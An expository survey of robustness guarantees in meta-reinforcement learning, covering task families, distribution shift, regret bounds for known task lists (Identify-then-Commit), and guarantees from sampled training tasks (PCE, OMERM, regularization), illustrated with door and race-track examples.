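# Robustness guarantees in meta-reinforcement learning with known and unknown task families

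## Tasks, task families and what the agent may know about them

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience. The usual motive is that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, often needs thousands of attempts at a single task, which is rarely practical outside a simulator. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout, and a robot that started from nothing in each one would take too long and might do damage. A robot that has trained in many kitchens can learn its way around a new one more quickly. According to the survey, this approach needs far more data during training and leaves the agent somewhat less general, because the learning method it acquires is fitted to the kitchens in the training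 set.

A robustness guarantee is a statement, proved from explicit assumptions, about how well such an agent will perform on a task it has not seen. The guarantee's strength depends on how much we assume about that task.

### One task, and the cost of learning it

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action) and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, often with later rewards discounted, and the value of a policy is its average return.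 Many authors use "task" and "MDP" interchangeably.

Experience usually comes in episodes, each a fresh start in the same task. Regret measures what the agent loses while it is still learning. Let V* be the value of the best policy for the task, and V₁, V₂ and so on the values of the policies that the agent uses in successive episodes. Over H episodes the regret is

(V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_H),

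averaged over chance. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, call this test-time regret when the agent incurs it on a new task after training has ended.

A toy problem illustrates these terms. One of ten doors gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent opens it, and the other nine give 0. The agent opens one door per episode, and the rewarding door stays the same throughout the task. This is an MDP with one state and ten actions. The best policy earns 1 in every episode, so the regret is the average number of failed tries. An agent that is told which door gives the reward has zero regret.

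### Many tasks

If any one of ten doors can lead to the reward, each possibility is a different MDP. Together, these MDPs form a task family, the set of tasks considered possible. A few parameters often describe a whole family. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses the example of a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies. The controls and the aim stay the same, but each degree of slipperiness gives slightly different transition probabilities. A task distribution assigns a probability to each task in the family.

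Meta-training repeatedly draws tasks from that distribution, lets the agent gather experience in each, and adjusts the agent so that it earns more across all of them. This produces a meta-policy, a rule that chooses an action from the current state and the experience gathered so far in the present task. The door example has only one state, so a fixed rule based on the state alone could not react to a failed try, while a meta-policy can rule out that door and try another. In meta-testing, the agent meets a new task and has to adapt using what it learned in meta-training.

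Suppose training uses only doors 1 to 4. These doors are the training support, the part of the family that training can draw tasks from. An agent that searches four equally likely doors in turn makes 0, 1, 2 or 3 failed tries, 1.5 on average. For ten equally likely doors, the average is 4.5. The narrower range therefore saves three failed tries per task on average, provided the reward is behind one of the four doors. If the reward is behind door 7, a policy confined to doors 1 to 4 never finds it, and its regret grows by one with every episode.

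*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) names two ways a test can differ from training. In an in-support shift, the task frequencies change but no new task appears, as when door 4 gives the reward much more often than it did in training. An out-of-support task is one that training could never have drawn, such as door 7. The common label "out-of-distribution" does not distinguish between the two. Hoppmann and Scholz apply it to tasks that do not come from the training distribution, while *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) applies it to a test distribution that differs entirely from the training one.

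Another common distinction is between interpolation and extrapolation. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines interpolation as testing on parameters within the limits of the training parameters, and extrapolation as testing outside those limits. An interpolation task can still be out of support. For example, if training uses only friction values of 0.2 and 0.8, a test at 0.5 is both. Expecting that test to be easy requires the further assumption that behaviour changes smoothly with friction. A similar assumption would be unjustified for door numbers, because knowing about doors 6 and 8 doesn't help an agent predict anything about door 7.

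The assumed task family may also be wrong. Suppose the agent is rewarded only when it opens door 3 in one episode and door 8 in the next. An agent that tries doors 1 to 10 in order rules out every task it considers possible without receiving a reward. Widening the training support from four doors to ten would not have helped. The correct description has 90 tasks, one for each ordered pair of different doors, instead of ten tasks with one door each, and its state must record which door the agent opened last.

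### Three questions that are easy to run together

Settings differ in how much the agent, or whoever trains it, knows about the task family. At one extreme, Mutti and Tamar assume the agent has trained long enough to know the transition probabilities and rewards of every task in a finite set. The only thing it doesn't know is which of those tasks it now faces. More often, the trainer has a sample of tasks and no list of the rest.

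**Does the agent receive the parameters of the test task?** Beck and colleagues use this question to distinguish multi-task reinforcement learning, where the agent gets a correct description of the task, from meta-reinforcement learning, where it must infer which task it is in. It can do this, for instance, by keeping a belief, which is a probability for each possible task, and updating it from experience. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong without the description. The task parameter and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only if they differ. Each action is right in only one of the two tasks, so an agent that sees neither the parameter nor the outcome of its earlier tries can only guess.

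However, Beck and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to use a task description if the description is a bare category label that never occurred in training. For example, "door 7" helps an agent that understands door numbers, but not one that has only learned a separate response to each of four labels.

Settings differ in whether the agent may interact with the test task before its performance counts. In zero-shot transfer, the agent's first attempt counts and it does not adapt. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this setting through separate sets of training and testing parameters. Other settings allow adaptation but count every episode. Others begin with some free episodes, which do not count, and Beck and colleagues note that these encourage the agent to take more risks while it explores.

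What the agent knows about the test task limits which guarantees are achievable. In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish a policy that is near-optimal "in expectation" from one that is near-optimal "in instance". The first does nearly as well as the best single policy over the whole task distribution, and the second does nearly as well as the best policy for the particular task the agent meets. Suppose one of four doors pays, each is equally likely, and the agent gets one try with no hint. The best single policy succeeds a quarter of the time, while the best policy for the task always succeeds. No amount of training closes that gap, because the agent can learn which door pays only in the test task. Three unscored episodes there do close it, because the agent either finds the paying door or rules out all but one. With ten doors,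 it needs nine episodes.

Any statement of a guarantee should include all three answers. An agent may know the entire family and still have to search, or it may receive exact parameters for a task far outside its training support. In Biedenkapp's example, trying either action once reveals the parameter, so being allowed to interact can make up for a missing description.

### What "robust" can mean

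In the weakest sense, an agent is robust if it does well *on average* over the task distribution, even if it does badly on some tasks. Suppose an agent must find the right door among ten equally likely ones. Searching from door 1 to door 10 every time and searching in a fresh random order each time both average 4.5 failed tries. But the fixed order takes nine failed tries when door 10 is right, while the random order averages 4.5 whichever door is right. An agent that is robust *in the worst task* would therefore use the random order. Mutti and Tamar use this second sense and require small regret on every task in the set. Ye and colleagues average regret over the distribution, so two regret bounds that look alike may guarantee different things.

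Robustness *under a shifted distribution* lies between these. Suppose the reward is behind door 1 in 70% of training tasks and behind doors 2, 3 and 4 in 10% each. Searching in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 then takes 0.6 failed tries on average. If the test distribution swaps the probabilities of doors 1 and 4, the same order averages 2.4 failed tries. A random order averages 1.5 in both cases, which is 0.9 more than the fixed order without the swap and 0.9 fewer with it, so the better choice depends on how likely the swap is. Formal versions take the worst case over an uncertainty set, which is a chosen collection of task distributions, or use conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst given fraction of tasks.

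Biedenkapp writes that policies trained against the worst possible setting act very conservatively and lose average performance. Ajay and colleagues argue that a robust meta-policy behaves differently, because it prepares for a wider range of tasks by exploring more widely. The door example gives their argument limited support, since a searcher that must cope with all ten doors has to open more of them.

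Wider exploration is a problem when exploring can do harm. The fourth sense of robust is therefore *safe throughout*. Suppose one of the losing doors sets off an alarm. An agent that opens it before finding the door with the reward has acceptably low regret but has still failed. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, describes robust safe methods as those that maximise worst-case expected return while respecting limits on cost across a prescribed set of transition probabilities. An agent that adapts must also respect these limits during its search, which a guarantee about its final policy does not ensure.

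### What changed, and when

Even "shifted" needs a qualifier. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changes and by the time at which it changes. Their taxonomy has five possible sources:

- the distribution of starting states;
- the observation mechanism, for example a camera that someone has moved;
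- the implementation of the policy, for example coarser rounding on new hardware;
- the transition probabilities;
- the reward mechanism.

The change may occur between training and deployment, during ongoing interaction, or both. If an agent visits new states only because its policy has improved, this does not count as a shift, because only learning has changed the process that generates its data.

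Wibowo and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness extends only to the sources and timing of change that someone has tested. In their re-analysis of published results on a simulated robot hand, for example, PIE-G, a method that learns from images, lost about 24% of its performance under mild changes of colour and 30% under severe ones. Its loss under changes of camera view rose from about 17% for mild changes to 81% for severe ones. The percentages are approximate because the reference scores were read off published graphs, but the increase for camera view is too large to depend on the exact values. None of the eleven studies that they classify, a selection they call illustrative, tests a change in observation or in policy implementation.

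The taxonomy can also label an experiment differently from the paper that reported it. Ajay and colleagues test simulated robots that must find a target in a new place, and describe the tasks as differing in their reward functions. Wibowo and colleagues classify the same tasks as differing in their starting states, because the rule "reward at the target" stays fixed and only the target moves. The door example can be read either way, as ten reward functions or as one prize behind a door chosen at the start, and the number of failed tries is the same under both readings. The label matters when comparing claims across papers, because two papers that both report robustness to "reward changes" may have tested different things.

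In most work on meta-reinforcement learning, the task changes between training and testing but stays fixed while the agent adapts at test time. The levels below order the assumptions about the task family and the test task in this setting from strong to weak. Each level must also specify whether the agent receives the task's parameters and whether it may practise before it is evaluated.

| Assumption | What remains uncertain | In the ten-door example |
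|---|---|---|
| All tasks known in full | Which of them the agent faces | Exactly one of ten listed doors pays |
| Family known from sampled tasks, test task from the same distribution | Tasks that the sample missed | Doors 1 to 4 paid in training, and the test door comes from the same draw |
| Same training support, different frequencies | How far the frequencies have moved | Door 4 now pays most often |
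| Same family, test task out of support | Whether anything learned in training carries over | Door 7 pays |
| Test task from a different family | Which states, actions or rules the description lacks | Two doors must be opened in order |
| Nothing known about the test task | Everything | Any rule at all may link doors to reward |

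## When every possible task is known in advance

Mutti and Tamar make the strongest assumption, which is that the agent has a complete list of M tasks and the only thing it doesn't know is which one is the test task. The tasks share states, actions and a starting state but differ in their transition probabilities and possibly in their rewards. The agent plays H episodes of T steps each. No real training run would give an agent this much information. Mutti and Tamar study this case because if perfect knowledge of the list did not speed up learning on the test task, approximate knowledge could not either.

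### A complete list does not beat the square root

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √H. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proved that knowing every possible task in advance does not change this. The paper's simplest construction has one state and M actions. In task i, action i gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε, and every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability ½. The agent knows all of this except i.

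Detecting a difference of ε between two success rates takes on the order of 1/ε² tries. With H = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 tries, which is all the agent has. Each wrong action loses 0.01 on average, so the total loss is around 100, or √H. The agent would detect a larger difference sooner and lose less per mistake with a smaller one. With M actions, the loss is of order √(MH). Mutti, Kwon and colleagues (2025) note in *A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits* that a list of just two tasks is enough to make the loss grow with √H.

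Chen and colleagues' full theorem shows that the loss is at least of order √(DMH), where M is the number of tasks and H is the number of steps in one uninterrupted run. D, the diameter, is the longest average travel time between any two states when the agent takes the quickest route. Without a list of possible tasks, the corresponding bound is √(DSAH), for S states and A actions, so having the list replaces the number of state-action pairs with M. With 1,000 pairs and ten tasks, the bound falls by a factor of ten, but it still grows with √H. Ye and colleagues' guarantee for pre-training also grows with √H, but uses a measure of the task distribution's complexity in place of M.

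The square-root bound is attainable to within a logarithmic factor. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with the candidate task whose best policy would earn the highest long-run reward, follows that policy, and drops the candidate once the observed transitions differ too much from its predictions. The agent may never identify its task, but if two tasks are too similar to tell apart, it loses little reward by confusing them for a while.

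### Separation and reachability

Regret can grow much more slowly if the list contains no near-duplicates. The usual condition is separation. For every pair of tasks i and j there must be at least one state s and action a such that

Σ |p_i(s′ | s, a) − p_j(s′ | s, a)| ≥ λ,

where the sum runs over all next states s′, p_i(s′ | s, a) is the probability in task i of moving to s′, and λ > 0 is the same for all pairs. The sum lies between 0 (identical behaviour) and 2 (no next state in common).

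A car that brakes hard in a certain bend might slide with probability 0.3 on race track A and 0.5 on race track B. The probabilities of sliding and of not sliding each differ by 0.2, so this bend separates the tracks by 0.4. The tracks may be identical everywhere else. Earlier work required a difference at every state and action, which Chen and colleagues point out is much more demanding.

The condition depends only on transitions, so two tasks that differ only in their rewards, like those in the earlier door example, do not satisfy it as written. They do satisfy it if finding the prize counts as a separate state.

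A state that reveals the task helps only if the agent can reach it. Mutti and Tamar therefore also assume reachability, meaning that for every state in every task, some policy reaches that state in at most T/2 steps on average, where T is the episode length. An agent following that policy reaches the state within a single episode at least half the time, because if more than half of the attempts took longer than T steps, the average would exceed T/2. The agent therefore needs at most two episodes on average.

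### Identify-then-Commit

When both conditions hold, the agent can identify its task and then stop exploring. Chen and colleagues devised the elimination procedure, and Mutti and Tamar adapted it to episodes, calling their version Identify-then-Commit.

1. Put all M tasks on a list of candidates.
2. Draw two candidates at random and find the state and action where their transition probabilities differ most.
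3. Collect n observations of what happens after that action in that state.
4. Compute how probable these observations are under each of the two candidates, and eliminate the less probable one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until one candidate is left.
6. Follow the best policy for the survivor in all remaining episodes.

Step 4 is a likelihood-ratio test. Suppose the car brakes in the revealing bend 100 times and slides 32 times. The probability of this result under track A, divided by its probability under track B, is (0.3/0.5)³² × (0.7/0.5)⁶⁸, or roughly 690, so the test eliminates track B. If the car had slid 45 times, the ratio would have been about 0.01 and the test would have eliminated track A. The threshold between the two outcomes is about 40 slides in 100.

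Step 3 takes most of the episodes. The quickest route to the bend may depend on the true task, which the agent doesn't know yet. So the agent takes each remaining candidate in turn and runs, for two episodes, the policy that would reach the bend fastest if that candidate were true. As long as the true task is still among the candidates, one of these policies reaches the bend at least half the time, but the episodes used on the others may be wasted.

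Many of the comparisons are between two wrong tasks, and it does not matter which one the agent eliminates. The procedure fails only if the true task loses a comparison.

### What identification costs

For every task on the list, Mutti and Tamar bound the regret of this procedure by

c · T · M² · log(MH) · log²(SMH/λ) / λ⁴,

where c is a constant and S is the number of states. Their summary drops the squared logarithm and gives the order as T M² log(MH)/λ⁴.

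The proof is mostly counting. Each of the M − 1 comparisons needs n observations, which take up to 2Mn episodes on average because of the detours through wrong candidates' routes. Each of these episodes adds at most T to the regret, since the reward per step is at most 1. With n of order log(MH) · log²(SMH/λ)/λ⁴, the true task loses any given comparison with probability at most 1/(MH), so the probability of ending up with the wrong task after all comparisons is below 1/H. That mistake could lead to regret as high as TH, so it adds at most T to the expected regret.

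Mutti and Tamar attribute the factor M² to the one-against-one tests in their introduction, but in their proof the tests contribute only one factor of M and navigation contributes the other. Bandits, which are tasks with a single state, require no navigation, so the second factor disappears and they prove a bound of order M log(MH)/λ⁴.

The bound improves on ordinary learning by growing more slowly with H. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 episodes, √H rises from 100 to 1,000, while the natural logarithm of H rises from about 9 to 14. But the factor multiplying the logarithm is large, and halving λ multiplies the bound by at least 16. With c set to 1 and the squared logarithm dropped, ten tasks separated by 0.4 give a bound of about 3,900 × T × log(10H). An agent that earned nothing would lose at most TH, so this bound is uninformative until H passes roughly 51,000. The bound is therefore useful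 mainly for very long deployments, though an actual run may do far better than it.

Could a cleverer procedure avoid the dependence on M? Under separation alone, Mutti and Tamar prove that it could not do so entirely. Their lower bound is of order

(T M log(H) / λ) · log(1/δ),

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The proof builds a list of tasks with two corridors. The first has M exits, one of which is best in the current task, while the others are worse by only 1/√H. An agent that stays there loses little in any episode but takes so long to find the best exit that its regret grows with √H. The second corridor has M exits that reveal the task, and every visit to them costs more, log(H)/√H. The cheapest course is to pay for the information first, and the amount of information needed grows in proportion to M.

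This theorem assumes that T > M and M − 1 ≤ H ≤ C for some fixed C, and the constant in its proof shrinks roughly as 1/√C. It therefore establishes the dependence on M over a bounded number of episodes, but does not show that regret grows with log H indefinitely. The two bounds also differ by one factor of M and several factors of 1/λ.

### Lists that make identification cheaper

The ten-door example shows why the number of tries can grow in proportion to M. Opening a losing door rules out only that door, so finding the prize among a hundred doors can take 99 failed tries. A sign showing whether the prize is to the left or the right could rule out many doors at once. Mutti and Tamar call a list strongly identifiable if the agent can identify the task, with high probability, using at most γM policies for some γ below 1. They analyze three kinds of structure that have this property.

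Suppose the tasks fall into K clusters of at most N tasks each, with N larger than K, and each cluster has a state and action where all its tasks differ from all tasks outside it by at least λ. The agent first finds the cluster and then the task within it. A film recommender could do this by testing a new user's taste for genres before individual films. Regret is of order T(K² + N²) log(NH)/λ⁴. Mutti and Tamar remark that this does not really avoid the quadratic dependence on the total number of tasks M, since N is about M/K. That is true when K is fixed, but if K is about √M, then K² + N² is only about 2M.

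In a tree structure, any set of remaining candidates can be split in two by a test at a single state and action. Every task in one part differs from every task in the other by at least λ, and neither part holds more than a fraction β of the set. If the tasks are rooms, for example, the test might be whether there is a window on the right. The number of tests is at most d = log(M)/log(1/β), and the regret is of order T d log(dH)/λ⁴. Mutti and Tamar also assume that one policy reaches the test state in all the remaining candidates, so the agent no longer has to try each candidate's route. With this assumption, the tree structure removes both factors of M.

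A small set of I revealing policies suffices to gather all the evidence. In each task, at least one of them reaches every revealing state and action within an episode with probability at least ½. The agent gathers its observations first, then runs all the comparisons on the stored data without running more episodes. The regret is of order T I log(MH)/λ⁴. However, the agent has to be given these policies. Mutti and Tamar sketch a way to compute them during the test instead, but it involves solving a type of problem that is intractable in general.

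The table compares the factor that depends on the number of tasks, leaving out constants, logarithms and λ.

| Structure of the list | Factor | M = 10 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only, Identify-then-Commit | M² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Separation only, lower bound | M | 10 | 100 |
| Clusters (2 groups of 5; 5 groups of 20) | K² + N² | 29 | 425 |
| Balanced binary tree | depth | 4 | 7 |
| Three revealing policies | I | 3 | 3 |

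The tree figures assume splits as even as possible. Three candidates can split no more evenly than two to one, so β is at least ⅔, and Mutti and Tamar's formula gives depths of about 6 and 11 instead. If each test can leave as many as 90% of the candidates, the depth for a hundred tasks rises to 44.

A dependence on log M is also possible when ordinary behaviour reveals the task. In *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025) consider m candidate models of a continuous system, such as a machine under automatic control. Their agent picks a model at random, favouring those that have predicted well, then follows that model's policy for a few steps, adding a little random noise to its actions. They assume that this noise is enough to expose every wrong model, under any policy and in any state, so each observation gives evidence about all m candidates.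 The regret over N steps is of order d(log N + log m)/Δ, where d is the number of action dimensions and Δ measures how clearly the noise separates the models. This assumption is much stronger than separation at a single state, but it means the agent doesn't have to travel to a particular state to tell the models apart.

For bandits, Mutti and colleagues replace the list of special structures with a single number, the classification coefficient C. It is the size of the hardest set of remaining candidates divided by the number of them that the best available test is sure to rule out. C equals 10 for the ten doors and about 2 for tests that always halve the set. The regret is of order C log²(MH)/λ², where λ is a slightly different measure of separation. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a family of hard lists in which the informative actions are never the rewarding ones. Since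 C can be as large as M, this bound supports the claim of linear growth in M more firmly than the corridor construction does.

They also ran the method, which turns the tests into a decision tree that a person can read. On a random list of 40 bandits with 40 actions each, it identified the task after fewer than 1,000 tries on average. On the hard lists, a competing algorithm that always picks the action with the most optimistic estimate kept choosing nearly optimal actions that gave it no information, and its regret rose steadily. Thompson sampling, which draws a task from the current belief and acts as if it were the true one, took slightly longer to settle but lost less reward during exploration. The experiments are small, and the agent knew the list exactly throughout. It is an open question whether the approach extends to tasks with many states.

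### A guarantee for every task or for the average task

All these bounds hold for whichever task on the list is the true one. They do not depend on how often each task occurs, so they remain valid if a task that was rare in training becomes common.

Much of meta-reinforcement learning instead aims for the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest average return over the task distribution. Chen and colleagues bound how much such a policy can lose on any one task. Suppose some policy loses at most B on every one of M equally likely tasks. The Bayes-optimal policy's average loss is then also at most B. Since no individual loss is negative, its loss on any one task is at most M × B, which would require the entire loss to fall on that task. With 100 tasks and B = 5, a policy could lose nothing on 99 tasks and 500 on the last, and its average loss would still be 5. If the tasks are not equally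 likely, the same argument gives a bound of B divided by the task's probability, which is a weak guarantee for a rare task.

Chen and colleagues needed this result to study domain randomization, a widely used method that trains a robot in a simulator whose friction, masses and other settings change at random, then deploys the trained policy in the real world. They define the sim-to-real gap as how much less reward this policy earns there than the best policy for the real world. They assume that the real world matches one of the simulator's settings and that training finds the Bayes-optimal policy. Under separation, the gap is of order D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/λ)/λ⁴, which is the reward lost to elimination in their setting multiplied by the extra factor of M. Without separation, the gap is at most of order D√(M³H log(MH)).

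Both results require a policy with memory. Without it, the loss in the worst case grows in proportion to H.

### Where the guarantee fails

As λ approaches zero, the number of observations needed goes to infinity, and Chen and colleagues note that the agent may then be unable to identify the task at all. Mutti and colleagues suggest treating two nearly identical tasks as one and accepting a small loss. This is reasonable for short deployments, but a loss of 0.01 per episode adds up to 100 after 10,000 episodes, which is no better than a loss that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Identify-then-Commit also wastes episodes telling apart tasks that differ clearly but have the same best policy.

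Chen and colleagues construct a list of tasks in which the agent starts with M possible actions, each leading into a branch it can never leave. Only one branch gives any reward, and it is a different branch in each task. The tasks differ sharply, but the agent reaches a state that reveals which task it is in only after making this irreversible choice. It chooses wrongly with probability 1 − 1/M and then receives no reward for the rest of the run, so its loss grows in proportion to H. Restarts would let the agent try another branch in the next episode, unless the wrong branch did permanent damage, such as destroying a robot.

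Errors in the agent's model can make it eliminate the true task. Suppose the model says that a car on track B slides 50% of the time, when the true figure is 38%. If the test rules out track B when the observed rate is below about 40%, it will tend to do so even when the car is on track B, and more observations make this error more likely. The problem is worse if the model gives a rare event zero probability because it never occurred in training, since a single occurrence then eliminates the true task. Mutti and Tamar leave the effect of such errors open. For bandits, Mutti and colleagues show that the regret bound still holds if the average error in the estimated rewards is below both a quarter of the separation and half the gap between the best action and the next best. They also give the number of training samples that ensures this, which grows with the inverse square of the separation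 or the gap, whichever is smaller.

If the true task is missing from the list, Identify-then-Commit still settles on a task from the list. It removes one candidate per comparison, stops when one is left, and never checks whether that candidate fits the observations. Suppose the list contains doors 1 to 10 and the prize is behind an eleventh. In each comparison, the agent opens one of two doors, finds nothing and crosses that door off. After nine comparisons, one door remains, which the agent may never have opened. The agent opens it in every remaining episode, and its regret grows by one each time.

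More tolerant methods still need some assumption about how the list is wrong. Muehlebach and colleagues' method can work without the true model only if one candidate is closest to it in every state and for every action. A road that is dry on one half and icy on the other would violate this condition if the list held only a fully dry road and a fully icy one. An agent that keeps a belief over the list can settle on a wrong task, and *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) finds no general guarantee that its average regret will ever fall. Chen and colleagues' optimistic algorithm compares predictions with observations throughout the run. If the true task is missing, the algorithm could rule out every task on the list, which would reveal the problem, but it doesn't specify what to do next.

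## When the family is known only from sampled training tasks

A trainer rarely has a complete list of tasks. The tasks usually come from a simulator or a backlog of past jobs, and the trainer doesn't know what other tasks that source could have supplied. The results below assume that the training tasks and the test task are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The trainer can therefore learn which tasks are common, but the training sample may not include rare ones.

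### Best on average and best for the task

As in the earlier four-door example, an agent with one try and no description of the task can only guess. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, and the reward is 1 for going left in the first or right in the second, and 0 otherwise. An agent that goes left with probability q earns ½q + ½(1 − q) on average, which is ½ for every q. The best policy for each task earns 1, so every policy averages ½ less than that, however long the agent has trained.

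This is the smallest case of a proposition by Ye and colleagues. If each task rewards a different action, the average loss is at least 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most common task. With two tasks that have probabilities of 90% and 10%, always choosing the common task's action gives an average loss of only 0.1, but a loss of 1 whenever the rare task comes up.

With a second try, the agent can switch after a failure. It then earns 1.5 out of 2 on average, and no agent without a task description can do better. Researchers use "regret" for both its shortfall from the best policy for the task, which is 0.5, and its shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy, which is zero.

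### What exact knowledge of the distribution is worth

Ye and colleagues study how much training can speed up an agent that is free to experiment in the test task. At best, training could give the agent exact knowledge of the task distribution, so they compare an agent that has this knowledge with one that doesn't, on bandits whose average rewards can take any values between 0 and 1. The informed agent uses the distribution optimally. The uninformed agent knows only how many episodes it will play, and runs a standard optimistic algorithm that favours actions which might still turn out to be good. The distribution can have any positive, continuous density, so it may be sharply concentrated but can't exclude any combination of rewards. As the number of episodes goes to infinity, the informed agent's average regret is still at least 1/16 of the uninformed agent's. Ye and colleagues conjecture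 that the true ratio could be arbitrarily close to 1.

Training supplies a fixed amount of information, while the amount the agent needs keeps growing. In the first episode, an agent that knows the task distribution has a clear advantage over one that doesn't and can only guess. After a million episodes, both have learned far more from the task itself. They still have to find out which of two almost equally good actions is better, and knowing the distribution helps little with that. The proof uses a family that contains near-ties of every size. The theorem does not rule out a large benefit for a separated list of tasks, which has no near-ties, and it does not limit what an agent can gain over a fixed number of episodes.

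### Policy Collection-Elimination

For a fixed number of episodes H, Ye and colleagues give an algorithm, Policy Collection-Elimination (PCE), that does benefit from training. It collects a small set of policies that includes a good one for almost every task. This avoids estimating the whole distribution, which would take a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of tasks. The total reward per episode is at most 1, and the tolerances ε and δ both equal 1/√H.

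Before the test:

1. Draw a batch of N tasks, where N starts at log(1/δ)/δ².
2. For each task in the batch, learn a policy that is close to the best for that task.
3. Run every policy on every task in the batch and record the average returns.
4. Say that a policy covers a task if it does within ε of that task's own policy, and also earns within ε of what it earned on the task it came from. Pick a small set of policies that covers all but a fraction 3δ of the batch.
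5. If the batch is too small, relative to the number of policies picked, to estimate coverage to within δ, double N and start again.

During the test:

6. Run the policy with the highest recorded return.
7. After n episodes with this policy, compare its average return with the recorded one. If they differ by more than 4ε + √(2 log(4H/δ)/n), drop the policy and return to step 6.

The procedure is safe because it starts with the policy that has the highest recorded return. If the set covers the test task, one of its policies has a recorded return close to the best achievable there. The policy now running has a recorded return at least as high, so it is close to optimal unless it falls short of its record, in which case the agent drops it. A shortfall that takes n episodes to detect is of order 1/√n per episode, so the agent loses about √n in total return before dropping the policy. When C policies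 share H episodes, these losses add up to at most about √(CH). The set fails to cover the test task with probability of order 1/√H, and the agent then loses at most H, which adds a term of order √H to the average loss.

The full bound is of order √(C(D) H log²H) + C(D), where D is now the task distribution and C(D) is the smallest number of tasks whose probabilities sum to at least 1 − 1/√H. C(D) replaces the number of states and actions in the usual bound for learning from scratch. If each task is half as likely as the one before, C(D) is 7 for H = 10,000 episodes and 10 for a million. For 1,000 equally likely tasks and 10,000 episodes, C(D) is 990. The square root of C(D)H is then about 3,100, but the logarithm raises the bound above 10,000, which is already the most the agent could lose. Ye and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of order at least √(C(D)H) on some distribution,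 so in the worst case only the bound's logarithmic factors can be improved.

C(D) counts individual tasks, so it works poorly when a parameter varies continuously. If friction can take any value in a range, any finite set of tasks has probability zero, and C(D) is infinite. PCE may still do well, because one policy can cover a whole interval of friction values. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the number of policies would be the better measure and leave a bound based on it to future work.

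Pre-training takes on the order of C(D)H tasks. For H = 10,000, the first batch has about 46,000 tasks, and step 3 runs 46,000 policies on each. Even if a single policy covered everything, step 5 would double the batch twice.

This bound is an average over tasks, unlike the bounds for a complete list. With 10,000 episodes, a task with probability 0.005 can stay uncovered. The agent might then lose the reward from all 10,000 episodes on that task, which would add only 50 to the average.

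### When the agent cannot practise

An agent that gets no practice on the test task has to aim for the single policy that performs best on average across tasks. Ye and colleagues' algorithm for this case is Optimistic Model-based Empirical Risk Minimization (OMERM). It draws N tasks once and keeps an estimated model of each, adding a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried. In every round, it finds the policy with the highest estimated return averaged over all N tasks and runs it for one episode in each. It outputs one of the policies it has run, chosen at random.

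If the number of training tasks N is of order log(P)/ε², the result is within ε of the best single policy with probability at least 2/3. Here P is the number of policies needed to approximate the policy class closely. Repeating the procedure and keeping the best result raises the probability. For S states, A actions and T steps, log(P) is at most about SAT, and for a smooth policy with d adjustable parameters it is about d. A problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps would need around 400,000 training tasks for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving ε quadruples this number, which Ye and colleagues note is the usual rate in supervised learning. The guarantee is also relative to an easier target, the best single policy, which earns only half the reward in the left-or-right example.

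### How many training tasks are enough

OMERM's policies depend only on the current state and the step number. There are vastly more possible meta-policies, because a meta-policy also depends on everything that has happened so far in the task. In *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021) study how well a meta-policy performs on new tasks, compared with the Bayes-optimal one, after unlimited training on N sampled tasks.

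The simplest approach is to choose the policy that does best on the sample. A textbook bound then requires N to grow with the number of possible histories, which is exponential in the number of steps. In the example with ten doors and five tries, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible histories, because each try involves one of ten doors and has one of two outcomes.

Sometimes the number of training tasks needed really does grow exponentially. Tamar and colleagues construct 2^T tasks, each with its own string of T binary digits. Whatever the agent does, the states it passes through very probably spell out the string, and only its last action affects the cost. The agent can read the string but has learned the right final action only for strings that appeared in training. If all strings are equally likely, a sample of 2^T tasks (about a million for T = 20) still misses about 37% of them.

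Their remedy is a regularization penalty, with weight λ, that is smallest when the policy gives all actions equal probability. The policy then stays close to random wherever the training tasks provide little reason to prefer an action. This makes training stable, in the sense that removing one of the N tasks changes the resulting policy's cost on any task by at most κ/(λN), for some constant κ. A policy that barely depends on any one training task should have about the same cost on new tasks as it did in training. However, the penalty can increase the regret by as much as 2λT.

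The weak point is κ, which depends on how much more likely the same history can be in one task than in another. If that ratio is q for a single step, κ can grow like q^(2T). In the door example q is infinite, because finding the reward behind door 3 is certain in one task and impossible in the other nine. Adding a little random noise to every transition makes q finite, but κ can still grow exponentially with T.

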